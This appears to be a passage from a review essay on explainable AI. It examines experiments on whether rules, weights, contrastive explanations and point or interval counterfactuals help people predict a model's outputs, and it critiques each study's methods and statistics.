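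The online study measured whether people know what an explanation leaves open, which is only part of what they need to predict a model's behavior. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested prediction directly, using a model that estimated the risk of loan default from seven features. A table of 16 loan requests showed how much each feature value had raised or lowered the estimated risk. Participants could load more requests and try invented ones. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online.

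Participants then answered eight questions about the model's output. In six, they chose among five ranges of risk, and in the other two they picked the riskiest or safest of three loans. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Everyone had seen explanations by then, so the scores don't show how much the explanations helped.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the online group rated its own understanding 4.33 before the explanations and 4.75 after them. The rating was still 4.63 after the test and fell to 3.64 only when people saw their results.

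Before the study, Chromik and colleagues suggested two reasons why people might overestimate their understanding. People may generalise from what they noticed in a few loans to the whole model. A single number for each feature can also hide interactions, so people may not realise that a value that matters a lot for one borrower hardly matters for another. Participants in the 2026 interviews showed a similar tendency to generalise, though the model and the kind of explanation were different.

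### Would a complete set of rules be enough?

People who think stated rules are enough can reasonably reply that these explanations were incomplete. Someone who reads "higher above 26 degrees with at most 17 minutes of exercise, otherwise lower" can predict model B in every case without knowing why it works that way. Conflicts between rules can be settled by adding another rule, such as "if both rules apply, the exercise rule takes priority". If a set of rules gives exactly one output for every input, people need no further explanation to predict the model.

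*ExSum* (2022) recommends a similar remedy. It criticises the habit of informally drawing conclusions about a model from one or a few local explanations, and proposes writing each conclusion as an explicit rule with measures of its quality. Its rules predict how much weight an explanation will give a feature, rather than the model's output.

Enough separate contrasts would also work, though it might take many. For model B at 28 degrees and 10 minutes of exercise, one contrast can show that a cooler day would lower the dose, and another can show that a longer run would lower it. Together they fill in three of the four cells in the earlier table, but the user still has to learn what happens on a cool day with a long run.

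The insulin system has six conditions, each either met or not met, so there are 64 combinations. If each contrast settles two combinations (the actual case and the altered one), a reader who knows nothing else about the system needs at least 32 contrasts to cover them all.

That number falls sharply if the reader knows how the system is organised. Suppose each factor has its own rule and a fixed order of priority settles conflicts. The reader needs six rules, a default for days when no rule applies, and at most nine facts about priority, one for each pairing of a factor that lowers the dose with one that raises it. The single sentence "any rule that lowers the dose takes priority" could replace all nine facts.

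A designer might add "because low blood sugar is the more urgent danger" to the rule. This reason doesn't change the prediction for any combination of the six factors. It might still help people remember the rule, or guess what the system would do with a seventh factor nobody had told them about.

The reply also casts doubt on van der Waa and colleagues' diagnosis. If the rules never conflicted in their test, participants needed only the six rules, and most of the rules group had probably read all six by the end of the learning phase. If the rules did conflict, participants lacked the order of priority. They didn't strictly need to know why the rules held in either case, though knowing might have made the rules easier to learn.

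However, a complete explanation is only useful if people can work with it. Chromik and colleagues' participants could look at as many loans as they liked, but the online group explored them for less than four minutes on average and the supervised group for about ten. A complete set of rules for a trained model can also be very long. In Vilone and Longo's comparison, the set that matched the income model most closely had 1,152 rules.

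## The case that memory and the form of the rules set the limit

A third view is that the rules may contain everything needed for a prediction, but readers can't always remember them or apply their conditions correctly.

This would explain the main result of the insulin experiment well. Participants could often name the decisive factor by remembering only that sleep matters and mood doesn't, but to predict the advice they also had to remember whether sleep raises or lowers the dose.

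Keeping the rules on the screen should improve predictions a good deal if memory is the problem, but not if the missing rationale is. The insulin experiment didn't test this because participants never made predictions with the rules in front of them. Hase and Bansal's gains from anchors were too uncertain in both of their tests to settle the question.

### Rules and weights, in view and hidden

Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested this with 340 people recruited online. A neural network used six attributes to sort either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. One group of participants learned about the network from a decision tree. A second saw weights, which are numbers to multiply each attribute by before adding up the results, and a third saw a random mix of the two.

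Each participant predicted the network's output for 40 cases and saw the right answer after each one. The explanation was on the screen for some cases and hidden for others. It was global, so the same tree or weights applied to every case. Both kinds of explanation agreed with the network on 90% of the cases, so someone who applied either one perfectly would score 90%.

| Forward accuracy | Rules in view | Rules hidden | Weights in view | Weights hidden |
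|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% | No significant change |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% | No significant change | 72.3% |

Accuracy with rules fell by 15 points on mushrooms and 11 on wine when people could no longer see the tree (both *p* < .001). Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people find rules harder to recall than to read, and that they can internalise weights more easily than rules.

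The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. On the mushroom task, people who could see the weights scored barely higher than people whose tree was hidden, so forgetting the weights could not have lowered their scores much. The evidence that people remember weights comes from the wine task, where they still scored 72.3% with the weights hidden. The researchers report only comparisons with *p* < .005, so they could have found a modest drop and not reported it.

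To get a sense of scale, suppose that a reader follows the tree correctly in a share *r* of the cases and tosses a coin in the rest. Their accuracy is then

0.9*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*)

The scores correspond to an *r* of 72% for mushrooms and 62% for wine when participants could see the tree, and 35% for both when it was hidden. The calculation assumes random guessing, which is not how real participants behave, but it suggests that many of them had trouble following the tree even when they could see it.

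These participants never received a reason for any rule, but they scored well above chance with the tree in view. This suggests that people can predict a model without knowing why its rules hold. However, a global tree shows how its conditions combine, which a single contrastive rule doesn't, so the result is not evidence that such a rule would be enough for people to predict the model.

### One wrong threshold

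Before the main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while they predicted cases. With the tree in view, students started at the top and compared one attribute after another with its threshold. When the tree was hidden, they tried to do the same from memory.

The students' remarks about the wine tree give most of the following rules, though some of the outcomes under "otherwise" are invented to complete them:

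- If alcohol is below 11%, the output is Type 2 when vinegar taint is below 0.33 and alcohol is above 9.8%. Otherwise it is Type 1.
- If alcohol is 11% or more, the output is Type 2 when vinegar taint is below 0.56 and sulphates are above 0.5. Otherwise it is Type 1.

For a wine with 10.5% alcohol and a vinegar taint of 0.45, the first rule applies, and 0.45 is above 0.33, so the tree's output is Type 1. A reader might remember the first rule but use 0.56, the vinegar threshold from the second. Since 0.45 is below 0.56, this reader would then check whether alcohol is above 9.8%, find that it is, and predict Type 2.

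One student described a slip of this kind, having compared a value with 0.56 when the tree's threshold was 0.72.

The mistake only matters for wines with 9.8% to 11% alcohol and a vinegar taint between 0.33 and 0.56. For every other wine, the reader gets the same answer as the tree, so they can go some time without noticing that they have the threshold wrong. A mistake at the top of the tree is worse. A reader who remembers the first alcohol threshold as 9.8% instead of 11% will take this wine down the wrong branch and check its sulphates, which don't affect the tree's output for it.

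Imprecision matters less with weights than with rules. Some students multiplied and added roughly, while others only noted whether each attribute was high or low and whether it raised or lowered the output. A slightly wrong weight shifts the total a little, which changes the prediction only if the total was already close to zero.

### How the cognitive model represents forgetting

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into a computer simulation of a participant, called CoXAM. Its memory follows ACT-R, an established theory of human cognition, and stores a tree as separate pieces of information, or *chunks*. Each chunk holds one of four things:

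- the attribute tested at a given point in the tree
- the threshold at that point
- where one of the branches leads
- the output at the end of a path

Each chunk has an *activation*, which depends on how often and how recently the person used it:

*A* = ln(Σ *t*^(−0.5)) − *m* + noise

The sum runs over all earlier uses of the chunk, and *t* is the time since each one. The penalty *m* is the number of details in which the chunk differs from what the person is trying to recall. The simulated person retrieves the chunk with the highest activation, or nothing if that activation is below a minimum.

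For example, suppose the reader needs the vinegar threshold of 0.33 and used it only once, 120 seconds ago. Its activation, leaving out the noise, is ln(0.091) = −2.39. The reader used 0.56 three times, 10, 60 and 120 seconds ago, which gives ln(0.537) = −0.62. Because 0.56 belongs to another point in the tree, a mismatch penalty of 1 lowers its activation to −1.62. That is still higher than −2.39, so the reader retrieves the wrong threshold, 0.56. A tree that tests the same attribute twice makes this confusion more likely.

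Small lapses also add up along a path. Someone who traces three tests from memory needs ten chunks: an attribute, a threshold and a branch for each test, and then the output. If each retrieval succeeds 90% of the time, the whole path succeeds only 35% of the time. (The match with the 35% above is a coincidence.)

By the same reasoning, a tree with two tests needs seven chunks, and readers should succeed with it 48% of the time. Participants with the shallower tree should therefore have done better, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared trees of depth two and three and found no significant effect of depth. This is evidence against the memory account, though perhaps not decisive. If readers who lose the path guess with a 50% chance of being right, the predicted scores with the tree hidden are 64% and 69%, and the study may have been too small to detect that 5-point gap.

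The simulation matches people's average scores closely, with a correlation of .91 across twelve combinations of dataset, explanation and visibility. However, the researchers fitted its settings to the same participants and didn't compare it with a version that never forgets. The closest comparison is with a much simpler model that always reads the tree correctly apart from random slips. On a measure that penalises extra settings, where lower is better, the simpler model did slightly better for mushrooms (47.1 against 52.5), while the full simulation did better for wine (48.8 against 57.3). So forgetting can produce scores like these, but the fit doesn't establish that forgetting caused them.

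### Choosing a change that flips the output

In a second session, the same participants saw 40 cases with the network's output and had to change one attribute just enough to reverse that output. Half the cases came with an explanation. On wine, people who had learned from rules succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for people who had learned from weights (*p* < .001). On mushrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly.

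Students who thought aloud while using the tree mostly did one of three things. Some moved the attribute at the top of the tree across its threshold, some did the same with the last attribute on the path, and some repeated a change they had made earlier, such as raising the alcohol. Repeating a change takes little effort, but one that worked for one wine may not work for the next.

The simulation suggests that something other than memory caused the low score for rules. The table shows how often simulated participants succeeded when they crossed a threshold, measured against the network, which is what counted, and against the tree itself.

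| Threshold crossing | Reverses the network's output | Reverses the tree's output |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, tree in view | 33.2% | 61.3% |
| Wine, tree hidden | 29.3% | 53.8% |
| Mushrooms, tree in view | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Mushrooms, tree hidden | 45.1% | 68.3% |

Hiding the tree lowers scores against the network by only about 4 points. The larger loss on wine, 28 points with the tree in view, comes from the difference between the tree and the network. The two agreed on 90% of the original cases, but the altered cases were new, and people who change a value "just enough" end up very close to the tree's threshold. They fail if the network's output changes slightly beyond that point. They received no feedback in this session, so they couldn't learn to make larger changes. LORE's counterfactual rules had a similar weakness. Giving readers a range of values that would reverse the output (an interval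 counterfactual) might avoid this problem if the range is accurate.

The corresponding loss for weights on wine was only about 10 points when simulated participants calculated the change. The wine tree's thresholds seem to have been in the wrong places for this task.

The tree's own figures are also well below 100%. Crossing a threshold moves a case to another branch, but the output there may be the same. In the reconstructed wine tree, raising a wine's alcohol from 10.5% to 11.5% does not change the output if its vinegar taint is 0.7.

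Repeating an earlier change explains only part of the low score. The simulation attributes about 43% of the rules group's choices to this habit, which succeeded roughly 23% of the time on wine. Threshold crossing succeeded about 31% of the time there, so replacing the habit entirely with threshold crossing would have raised the group's score by only a few points. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also note that memory limits did not affect performance in this session.

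### Whether the drop shows forgetting

The main evidence for the memory view is therefore the forward results, which have no baseline. Every participant saw an explanation at some point and learned the network's output after each prediction. That feedback may explain some, and possibly all, of the 63.9% with the tree hidden.

A companion study by the same team did include a group that never saw explanations. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, had 335 people learn from ten cases with feedback and then predict further cases without it, in each of two sessions. They tested two kinds of local explanation. *Importance* shows how much each attribute mattered in a case, and *attribution* also shows which output it favoured. Here are the shares of correct predictions:

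| Dataset | Never explained | Importance hidden | Importance in view | Attribution hidden | Attribution in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 61.3% | 69.1% | 65.4% | 66.7% | 83.8% |
| Income | 68.4% | 73.7% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 85.8% |
| Forest cover | 58.0% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 56.6% | 94.7% |

On wine, people who never saw an explanation scored 61.3%, close to the 63.9% for people whose tree had been hidden. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different networks, numbers of attributes and amounts of feedback. If it holds, the tree gave almost no benefit once it was hidden, which would make the memory problem worse than the drop alone implies.

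The table also weakens the claim that people remember weights but not rules. On forest cover, people scored 94.7% with attributions in view and 56.6% without them. Attributions apply to a single case, and adding them up gives the output almost directly, so people have little to base a prediction on when a new case comes without them. The weights in the earlier study were the same for every case, so people could apply them to new ones.

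The *CoAX* paper describes a general trend of lasting benefit from earlier explanations, but only one of its six comparisons with the never-explained group is statistically significant, the one for importance explanations on the wine dataset.

Participants may also have made little effort to memorise the tree. The printed tutorial told them they did "NOT need to copy down this explanation" because they would see it again. If so, the drop shows what people learn without trying, as in the insulin experiment, rather than what they could learn if they tried.

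The tutorials differed in another way that could matter. The tutorial for weights suggested focusing on attributes that usually contribute a lot to the total, and the printed tutorial for rules gave no such shortcut. For example, the weights tutorial said that high vinegar taint usually leads to Type 1 unless alcohol or sulphates are also high. The weights group could have remembered that example and forgotten every number. If so, part of the advantage of weights on wine came from a short verbal rule, which is closer to a contrastive rule than the tree was.

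Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check before the main task, which is 47% of the 640 who were either included or screened out. They don't report how many failed in each group. The 78.7% therefore describes people who had shown they could read the display, and a typical user would probably do worse. The exclusions fit the view that the form of an explanation is an obstacle, though some of the check's questions were about the general display rather than the explanations.

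It is uncertain how much of this applies to contrastive rules. A single contrast about temperature has far fewer parts than a tree, and most people could probably remember it for a day. But a user has more contrasts to remember over time. Six factors, each with a direction and a threshold, make twelve details, and the user also has to work out how the rules combine without ever seeing them side by side.

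### When the reader has to know the foil

Contrast can shorten an explanation by leaving out what the reader already knows, but the reader then has to supply the missing part. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether the shorter explanation is worth that extra effort.

In the experiment, a character called Bob moves through a maze according to a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every position. Participants first memorised the policy of another player, Alice. She moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays put if something blocks her. A complete explanation was a decision tree that gave Bob's action for every position. A contrastive explanation was a tree that gave his action only where it differed from Alice's and said "same as Alice" everywhere else.

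Participants predicted Bob's next move with the tree in view. If a contrastive tree led to "same as Alice" at a vertical position of 7, they had to recall that Alice moves up at that position and then check whether the square above was free. The contrast differs from the one in the insulin example because the foil is a whole policy rather than another output for one case, but the task still directly tests whether contrast helps people predict.

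The trees were either small (three tests deep, with four or five endpoints) or large (five deep, with nine or ten). Everyone used both kinds of explanation in all four combinations of size.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, contrastive | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference (*p* = .052) |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete faster (*p* = .004) |
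| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference (*p* = .68) |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete faster (*p* < .001) |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but with about fifty pairs of answers in each row, only a large difference would have been. The clearest result is that participants were never significantly faster with contrastive explanations, even when those explanations were much smaller. Participants also found complete explanations easier whenever the complete tree was small.

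Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the effort of keeping Alice's policy in mind may be the cause. Participants probably hadn't forgotten the policy, since 98% answered a question about it correctly halfway through. A test listed in the appendix also found no significant effect of referring to Alice's policy (*p* = .60). The extra effort is therefore unexplained, but it might come from having to deal with two policies at once, whether or not an answer depends on both.

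Tree size had a clearer effect. Participants were much slower with large contrastive trees than with small ones (*p* < .001). They were also slower with large complete trees, but that difference was not significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests. So the form of rules can affect how hard they are to use, even when they are accurate and fully visible. Here too, comprehension questions excluded many volunteers (36 of 87).

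Contrast might be more useful when explanations are very long. Narayanan and colleagues expect this, but they kept their trees small enough to fit on a screen. For someone who switches insulin systems after years of using one, "the same as before, except below 10 degrees" may well be the best explanation.

### Shorter explanations and what people make of them

On the memory view, contrast is appealing largely because it can make explanations shorter. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) measured how much shorter they can be. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans they have committed to), so their explanations come directly from the program's structure, without a surrogate model.

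In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee and the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts: the agent had its own card, and it prefers using that one.

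Across 1,000 randomly generated agents, the median length of contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same once full explanations had more than ten parts. This is an advantage if readers can hold only a few things in mind.

Winikoff then compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation in a study with 104 participants after exclusions. Three scenarios involved a pancake-making robot and three involved a search-and-rescue drone. People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, and showed no significant preference in the last two. They did not rate contrastive explanations as better in quality or closer to the right level of detail.

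Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale for both systems. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can put people off.

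Contrastive explanations scored significantly higher on self-rated understanding in one of the six scenarios (*p* = .041). Six independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. Participants did not have to predict what the robot or the drone would do next, so "effectiveness" here means trust, confidence and a feeling of understanding.

In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with flipping it by throwing, so it left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped. Winikoff attributes the preference to participants not having considered throwing the pancake. A person would also need the omitted fact to predict when the robot will flip the next pancake.

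## Do counterfactuals and ranges help with new cases?

Participants in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study predicted less accurately once they could no longer see a decision tree. An explanation with less to remember might work better, and the simplest is a single example. A *point counterfactual* gives one altered input that would have changed the output. If the insulin system advises a lower dose when it is 5 degrees, the user might read that it would have advised a normal dose at 31 degrees. An *interval counterfactual* gives a range instead, such as 31 to 35 degrees.

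Both resemble a contrastive rule like "above 30 degrees, normal dose", but they make different claims about the other features. Let *f* be the model and *b* the foil:

- A point counterfactual is a single input *x*′ for which *f*(*x*′) = *b*.
- An interval counterfactual gives a lower and an upper bound for each feature, and *f*(*z*) = *b* for every input *z* that stays within all the bounds.
- A contrastive rule sets conditions on a few features, and *f*(*z*) = *b* for most inputs *z* that meet them.

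Suppose the user had slept eight hours. The point counterfactual then gives the advice only for a 31-degree day after eight hours of sleep, with everything else unchanged. If the interval allows seven to nine hours of sleep, it also covers a 33-degree day after seven and a half hours. The rule doesn't restrict sleep, so it also covers a hot day after four hours of sleep, though it may be wrong there. An interval therefore covers more cases than a point and is less likely to be wrong than a rule.

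*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for computing such ranges to help people obtain a different decision. A person may be unable to make the exact changes in a single counterfactual, but a range gives them some choice, and the new decision still holds if a value ends up slightly off target. A range can help someone predict an unrelated case only if it is wide enough to include that case.

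### House prices, with and without help

The most direct comparison of point and interval counterfactuals is an online experiment from early 2025. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with a model's help. They randomly assigned each person to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. (The abstract calls this a within-subjects design, but each person was in only one group.) They also randomized whether the explanations appeared as sentences, a table or a picture.

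The model, a large collection of decision trees, used ten features and accounted for 77% of the variation in prices for houses outside its training data. Each counterfactual showed how a house would have to differ for its predicted price to be 50,000 lower. The intervals came from Maragno and colleagues' method and spanned 10% of each feature's range.

These intervals are narrow when combined. Five of the features were measurements: the length and width of the plot, the living area, the garden size and the year of construction. If houses were spread evenly over all five, each interval would contain about a tenth of the houses, and all five together would contain about one in 100,000 (0.1⁵), before counting the other features. Real houses cluster, since big gardens tend to go with big plots, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, a set of intervals this narrow is much closer to a single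 point than to a general rule.

The experiment had three blocks:

| Block | What participants saw before answering | What they did | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 houses) | Features, the model's prediction, the explanation | Estimated the true price | True price |
| 2 (20 houses) | Features only | Estimated the true price and the model's prediction | True price, prediction, explanation |
| 3 (30 houses) | Features only, with three of the ten hidden for half the houses | Chose whether the model or they themselves would estimate the price | None |

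In the first block, the interval group's estimates were closer to the true prices than the control group's (*p* < 0.05). The difference was about 0.16 standard deviations of the error, after a transformation that made the errors more evenly distributed. The difference was 0.12 for point counterfactuals (*p* = 0.079) and 0.10 for feature importance (*p* = 0.163).

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the explanation types, and the gap between intervals and points was only about 0.04 standard deviations. These findings don't support their claim that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" over the other types.

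They also describe the first block as a measure of model understanding, but it measures how well people estimate prices with assistance, and people can do that well without understanding the model. Suppose the model predicts €430,000 for a house worth €400,000, and two people would each have guessed €500,000 unaided. One settles halfway between the prediction and their own guess and is off by €65,000. The other copies the prediction and is off by €30,000. Copying scores better but doesn't require knowing how the model values a garden. If interval explanations only made people stick closer to the prediction, they would still have produced this result.

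The third block makes that reading more plausible. When participants could see all ten features, only the interval group handed the decision to the model significantly more often than the control group (*p* < 0.01). When three features were missing, every group chose the model most of the time and the differences between groups disappeared. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so the extra reliance probably improved their scores. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether intervals help people decide *when* to rely on it.

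The second block tested prediction. Participants saw only a house's features and had to estimate what the model would predict. No group did significantly better than another at this or at estimating the true price, even though the feedback continued to include explanations. Someone in the interval group had read 39 of them before the last house. Röber and colleagues conclude that there was "limited transfer of understanding".

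With about 59 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups of roughly half a standard deviation in people's average scores, by the same approximation as for the insulin study. A smaller benefit could have been missed. The task was also hard, because participants had to produce a number rather than choose between two outputs. In the first block they had been asked about true prices, which gave them little reason to study the model.

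The paper first describes the 50,000 reduction as relative to the *true* price and then, in the next sentence, as relative to the *predicted* price. If the first description is correct, the counterfactuals contained a clue to the true price, because reaching the target would have required an unusually large change when the model had overvalued a house. An attentive participant might have learned something from this in the first block, but it would not have helped them predict the model in the second.

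Men in the study made larger errors than women and relied on the model less, whatever explanation they received. The researchers had not set out to examine this difference, and neither education nor experience with AI explained it.

### Predicting a drink-driving app

Counterfactuals might help more with a simpler model. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) used an imaginary app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app considers units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person's stomach is full. The study is an early version of Warren, Byrne and Keane's *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (2023).

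The 127 participants first predicted the app's decisions for 40 people. After each answer they learned what the app had decided. One group also read a point counterfactual, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. Another read a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"). The control group read only that John was over the limit. All three groups then predicted the app's decisions for 40 new people, without feedback or explanations.

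Over the two phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant (*p* = .003). The paper gives this difference as 0.22 standard deviations, which looks too low. The groups' scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points, so a gap of 4.6 points is closer to 0.6 standard deviations.

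This is better evidence about new cases than the averages might suggest. People saw each explanation with the feedback, after making their prediction, so even in the first phase they were predicting cases whose explanations they had not yet read. The benefit was similar in both phases, which is a little odd because nobody had read an explanation before the first case, so the gap should have grown with practice. The counterfactuals may have had their effect within the first few cases, or the group that saw them may have included somewhat better guessers.

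Another possible explanation is that the counterfactuals made people more willing to commit to an answer. Participants could answer "don't know", at least in the first phase. If the score counted those responses as wrong, giving fewer of them would have raised the group's accuracy even if its knowledge had not improved.

The benefit is still notable because the insulin study found no effect on prediction. Warren and colleagues had almost three times as many people in each group, and had participants make 40 predictions, each followed by a correction, before the final test. Either difference could explain why they found an effect. So could the type of explanation, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether a point counterfactual teaches people more than a rule.

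The causal group also cannot substitute for a group given rules, because an explanation such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units" contains no threshold and applies only to John.

People learned about some features more easily than others. Each case in both phases had one feature that would have reversed the decision if changed, and the second phase's instructions asked people to consider that feature in particular. Between the first phase and the second, accuracy improved on cases where it was gender or stomach fullness, which are categorical features with two possible values each, but not on cases where it was units, weight or drinking time, which are continuous. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to this, so the improvement seems to have come from practice.

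Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of values a feature can take matters more than its type. People did worst on drinking time and weight, which took 60 and 36 values in the materials. This may be because a point counterfactual about a categorical feature gives the outcome for the only other value that person could have, while one about weight leaves the outcome unknown for dozens of values. If John would have been under the limit at 90 kg instead of 75, a reader still doesn't know whether he would have been under it at 80, and the boundary is different for someone who drank more.

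A rule or an interval might help people predict new cases because it divides a continuous feature into values that meet the condition and values that don't. Anyone who remembers the 30 can treat "above 30 degrees" as a yes-or-no feature. Warren and colleagues didn't test this, and Röber and colleagues' intervals were too narrow to divide the range usefully.

### What people already believe about the domain

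Most adults have some idea of how drink affects driving, and participants may have been using that knowledge instead of the explanations. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) tested this by showing some participants the drink-driving app and others the same cases presented as decisions about whether a chemical was safe to handle. In the chemical version, stomach fullness, for example, was relabelled as a technical rating that few people would recognise.

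In the first experiment, 177 people read 16 cases, each with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then predicted the app's decisions for 16 new cases without seeing any explanations. The explanations gave only the direction of a change, not the amount. For example, Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol". There was no group without explanations.

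People predicted 66% of the decisions correctly in the familiar domain and 56% in the unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 50%. Counterfactual explanations did not help people predict better than causal ones did in either domain (*p* = .71), although people rated the counterfactual ones more helpful.

In a later experiment, Celar and Byrne showed another 184 people an app that was always wrong. They reversed every decision and adjusted the explanations to fit, so that drinking less would put someone over the limit. In the chemical version, where nobody could tell that the decisions were wrong, people's predictions matched the reversed app 52% of the time. In the drink-driving version they matched it only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Even after reading 16 absurd decisions, people still tended to predict that the app would make the sensible one.

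The two experiments together allow a rough estimate of how much people learned. The app has only two outputs, so anyone who matches the reversed app 42% of the time must match the original 58% of the time. If prior beliefs alone would produce a score of *p*, and reading the 16 cases moves it *L* points towards whatever the app does, then *p* + *L* = 66 and *p* − *L* = 58 for drink-driving. The corresponding values for chemicals are 56 and 48, so the estimate of *L* is 4 points in both domains.

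| | Drink-driving | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the correct app | 66% | 56% |
| Match with the reversed app | 42% | 52% |
| Estimated score from prior beliefs (*p*) | 62% | 52% |
| Estimated gain from the 16 cases (*L*) | 4 points | 4 points |

On this estimate, the whole advantage of the familiar domain comes from what people believed beforehand, and they learned equally little about the app in both domains. The calculation assumes that people learn as readily from an app whose decisions contradict their beliefs as from one whose decisions match them, which is doubtful for drink-driving. It also uses different participants for the two experiments. Everyone saw both the decisions and the explanations, so the 4 points are their combined effect, and the explanations alone may have contributed less, or nothing.

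The insulin user is in a familiar domain and will already have ideas about exercise and blood sugar. Those ideas will improve their predictions if the system's rules match them, but will mislead them if the system has learned something odd from its data. Celar and Byrne's participants were more confident in the familiar domain even when the app was wrong. The human test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tries to keep people's own ideas from misleading them by telling them to predict the system's answer and not give their own. Celar and Byrne's prompt also asked for the app's prediction, so an instruction may not be enough.

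Counterfactuals did have an advantage when people made their own decisions instead of predicting the app's. In another experiment, 173 people went through the same 16 cases with correct decisions, then imagined that 16 new cases were about themselves and decided whether they would drive, or handle the chemical. Their decisions agreed with the app's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. Again, no group went without explanations.

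People did better after counterfactuals when the right answer was that it was safe to go ahead, and better after causal explanations when it was unsafe. Celar and Byrne point out that in both situations the better explanation is the one that mentions the bad outcome ("would have been over the limit if ..." for a safe case, "was over the limit because ..." for an unsafe one). A contrastive explanation with one rule for the fact and another for the foil would always mention the bad outcome, so it might help people with both safe and unsafe cases, but this hasn't been tested.

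### Learning to feed aliens

The clearest benefit of counterfactuals comes from a game set in a domain unfamiliar to every player. In Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer's *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), players feed a pack of small aliens called shubs, choosing zero to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree determines whether the pack grows or shrinks. Players make 12 feeding decisions and try to finish with as many shubs as possible.

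After every second decision, all players reviewed their last two choices and the results. Half also saw point counterfactuals, which showed a combination of leaves that would have worked better. An algorithm computed these from the model during the game, whereas van der Waa and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand. The counterfactuals were not on the screen while players chose the next meal, but they kept appearing throughout the game, and there was no final test without them. Players chose inputs to get a good result and never had to predict the model's output.

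Kuhl and colleagues ran the game twice, with 39 and 43 people in the analysis. In the harder version, the pack grew with the amount of plant 2 (up to five leaves), but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The easier version dropped the condition on plant 5.

In the harder version, players with counterfactuals were significantly ahead from the ninth decision. Everyone started with 20 shubs, and every player in the control group ended with two, the minimum the game allows. In the easier version, some control players improved, but players with counterfactuals were ahead from the fifth decision.

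A little arithmetic shows why the control group had such trouble. Each plant can have seven amounts, so the share of all meals that meet the conditions in the harder version is

5/7 × 2/7 × 3/7 ≈ 9%

and many of those still contain too little of plant 2 for the pack to grow. Someone who chose all 12 meals at random would have a one-in-three chance of never meeting the conditions at all, and would then learn almost nothing from the results. In the easier version the share is about 20%, and the chance of missing every time falls to 6%. A counterfactual takes the player straight to a meal that works better. That solves the problem of finding one, which was the main obstacle in the harder version.

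It also means that a player could do well without knowing which plants mattered, by copying a meal that had worked, since it would work every time. Some players did learn which plants mattered. After the harder game, those who had seen counterfactuals identified both the relevant and the irrelevant plants better than the control group. After the easier game, the groups did not differ significantly on that measure, although all the players with counterfactuals recognised plant 2 as relevant, compared with 57% of the control group.

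Kuhl and colleagues give another reason why they found a benefit where others had found none. In the insulin experiment and in Lim and colleagues' study, people read a series of explanations and then took a separate test. In the Alien Zoo, players acted on each explanation and soon saw the result. This difference could well matter, and it would be easy to check by adding a round in which players predict the effect of meals someone else has chosen.

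Later versions of the game varied the counterfactuals. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found that players learned more from the closest alternative than from one that the algorithm had constrained to be plausible, perhaps because a smaller change leaves fewer possible reasons for the different result. In the AIhub interview *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), Kuhl discusses a study in which players who saw how they could have done better outperformed every other group at some point in the game. They also identified the relevant plants better than players who saw how they could have done worse. Röber and colleagues' counterfactuals all described a cheaper house, so their participants never saw what would have raised a price.

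### Which new cases showed a benefit

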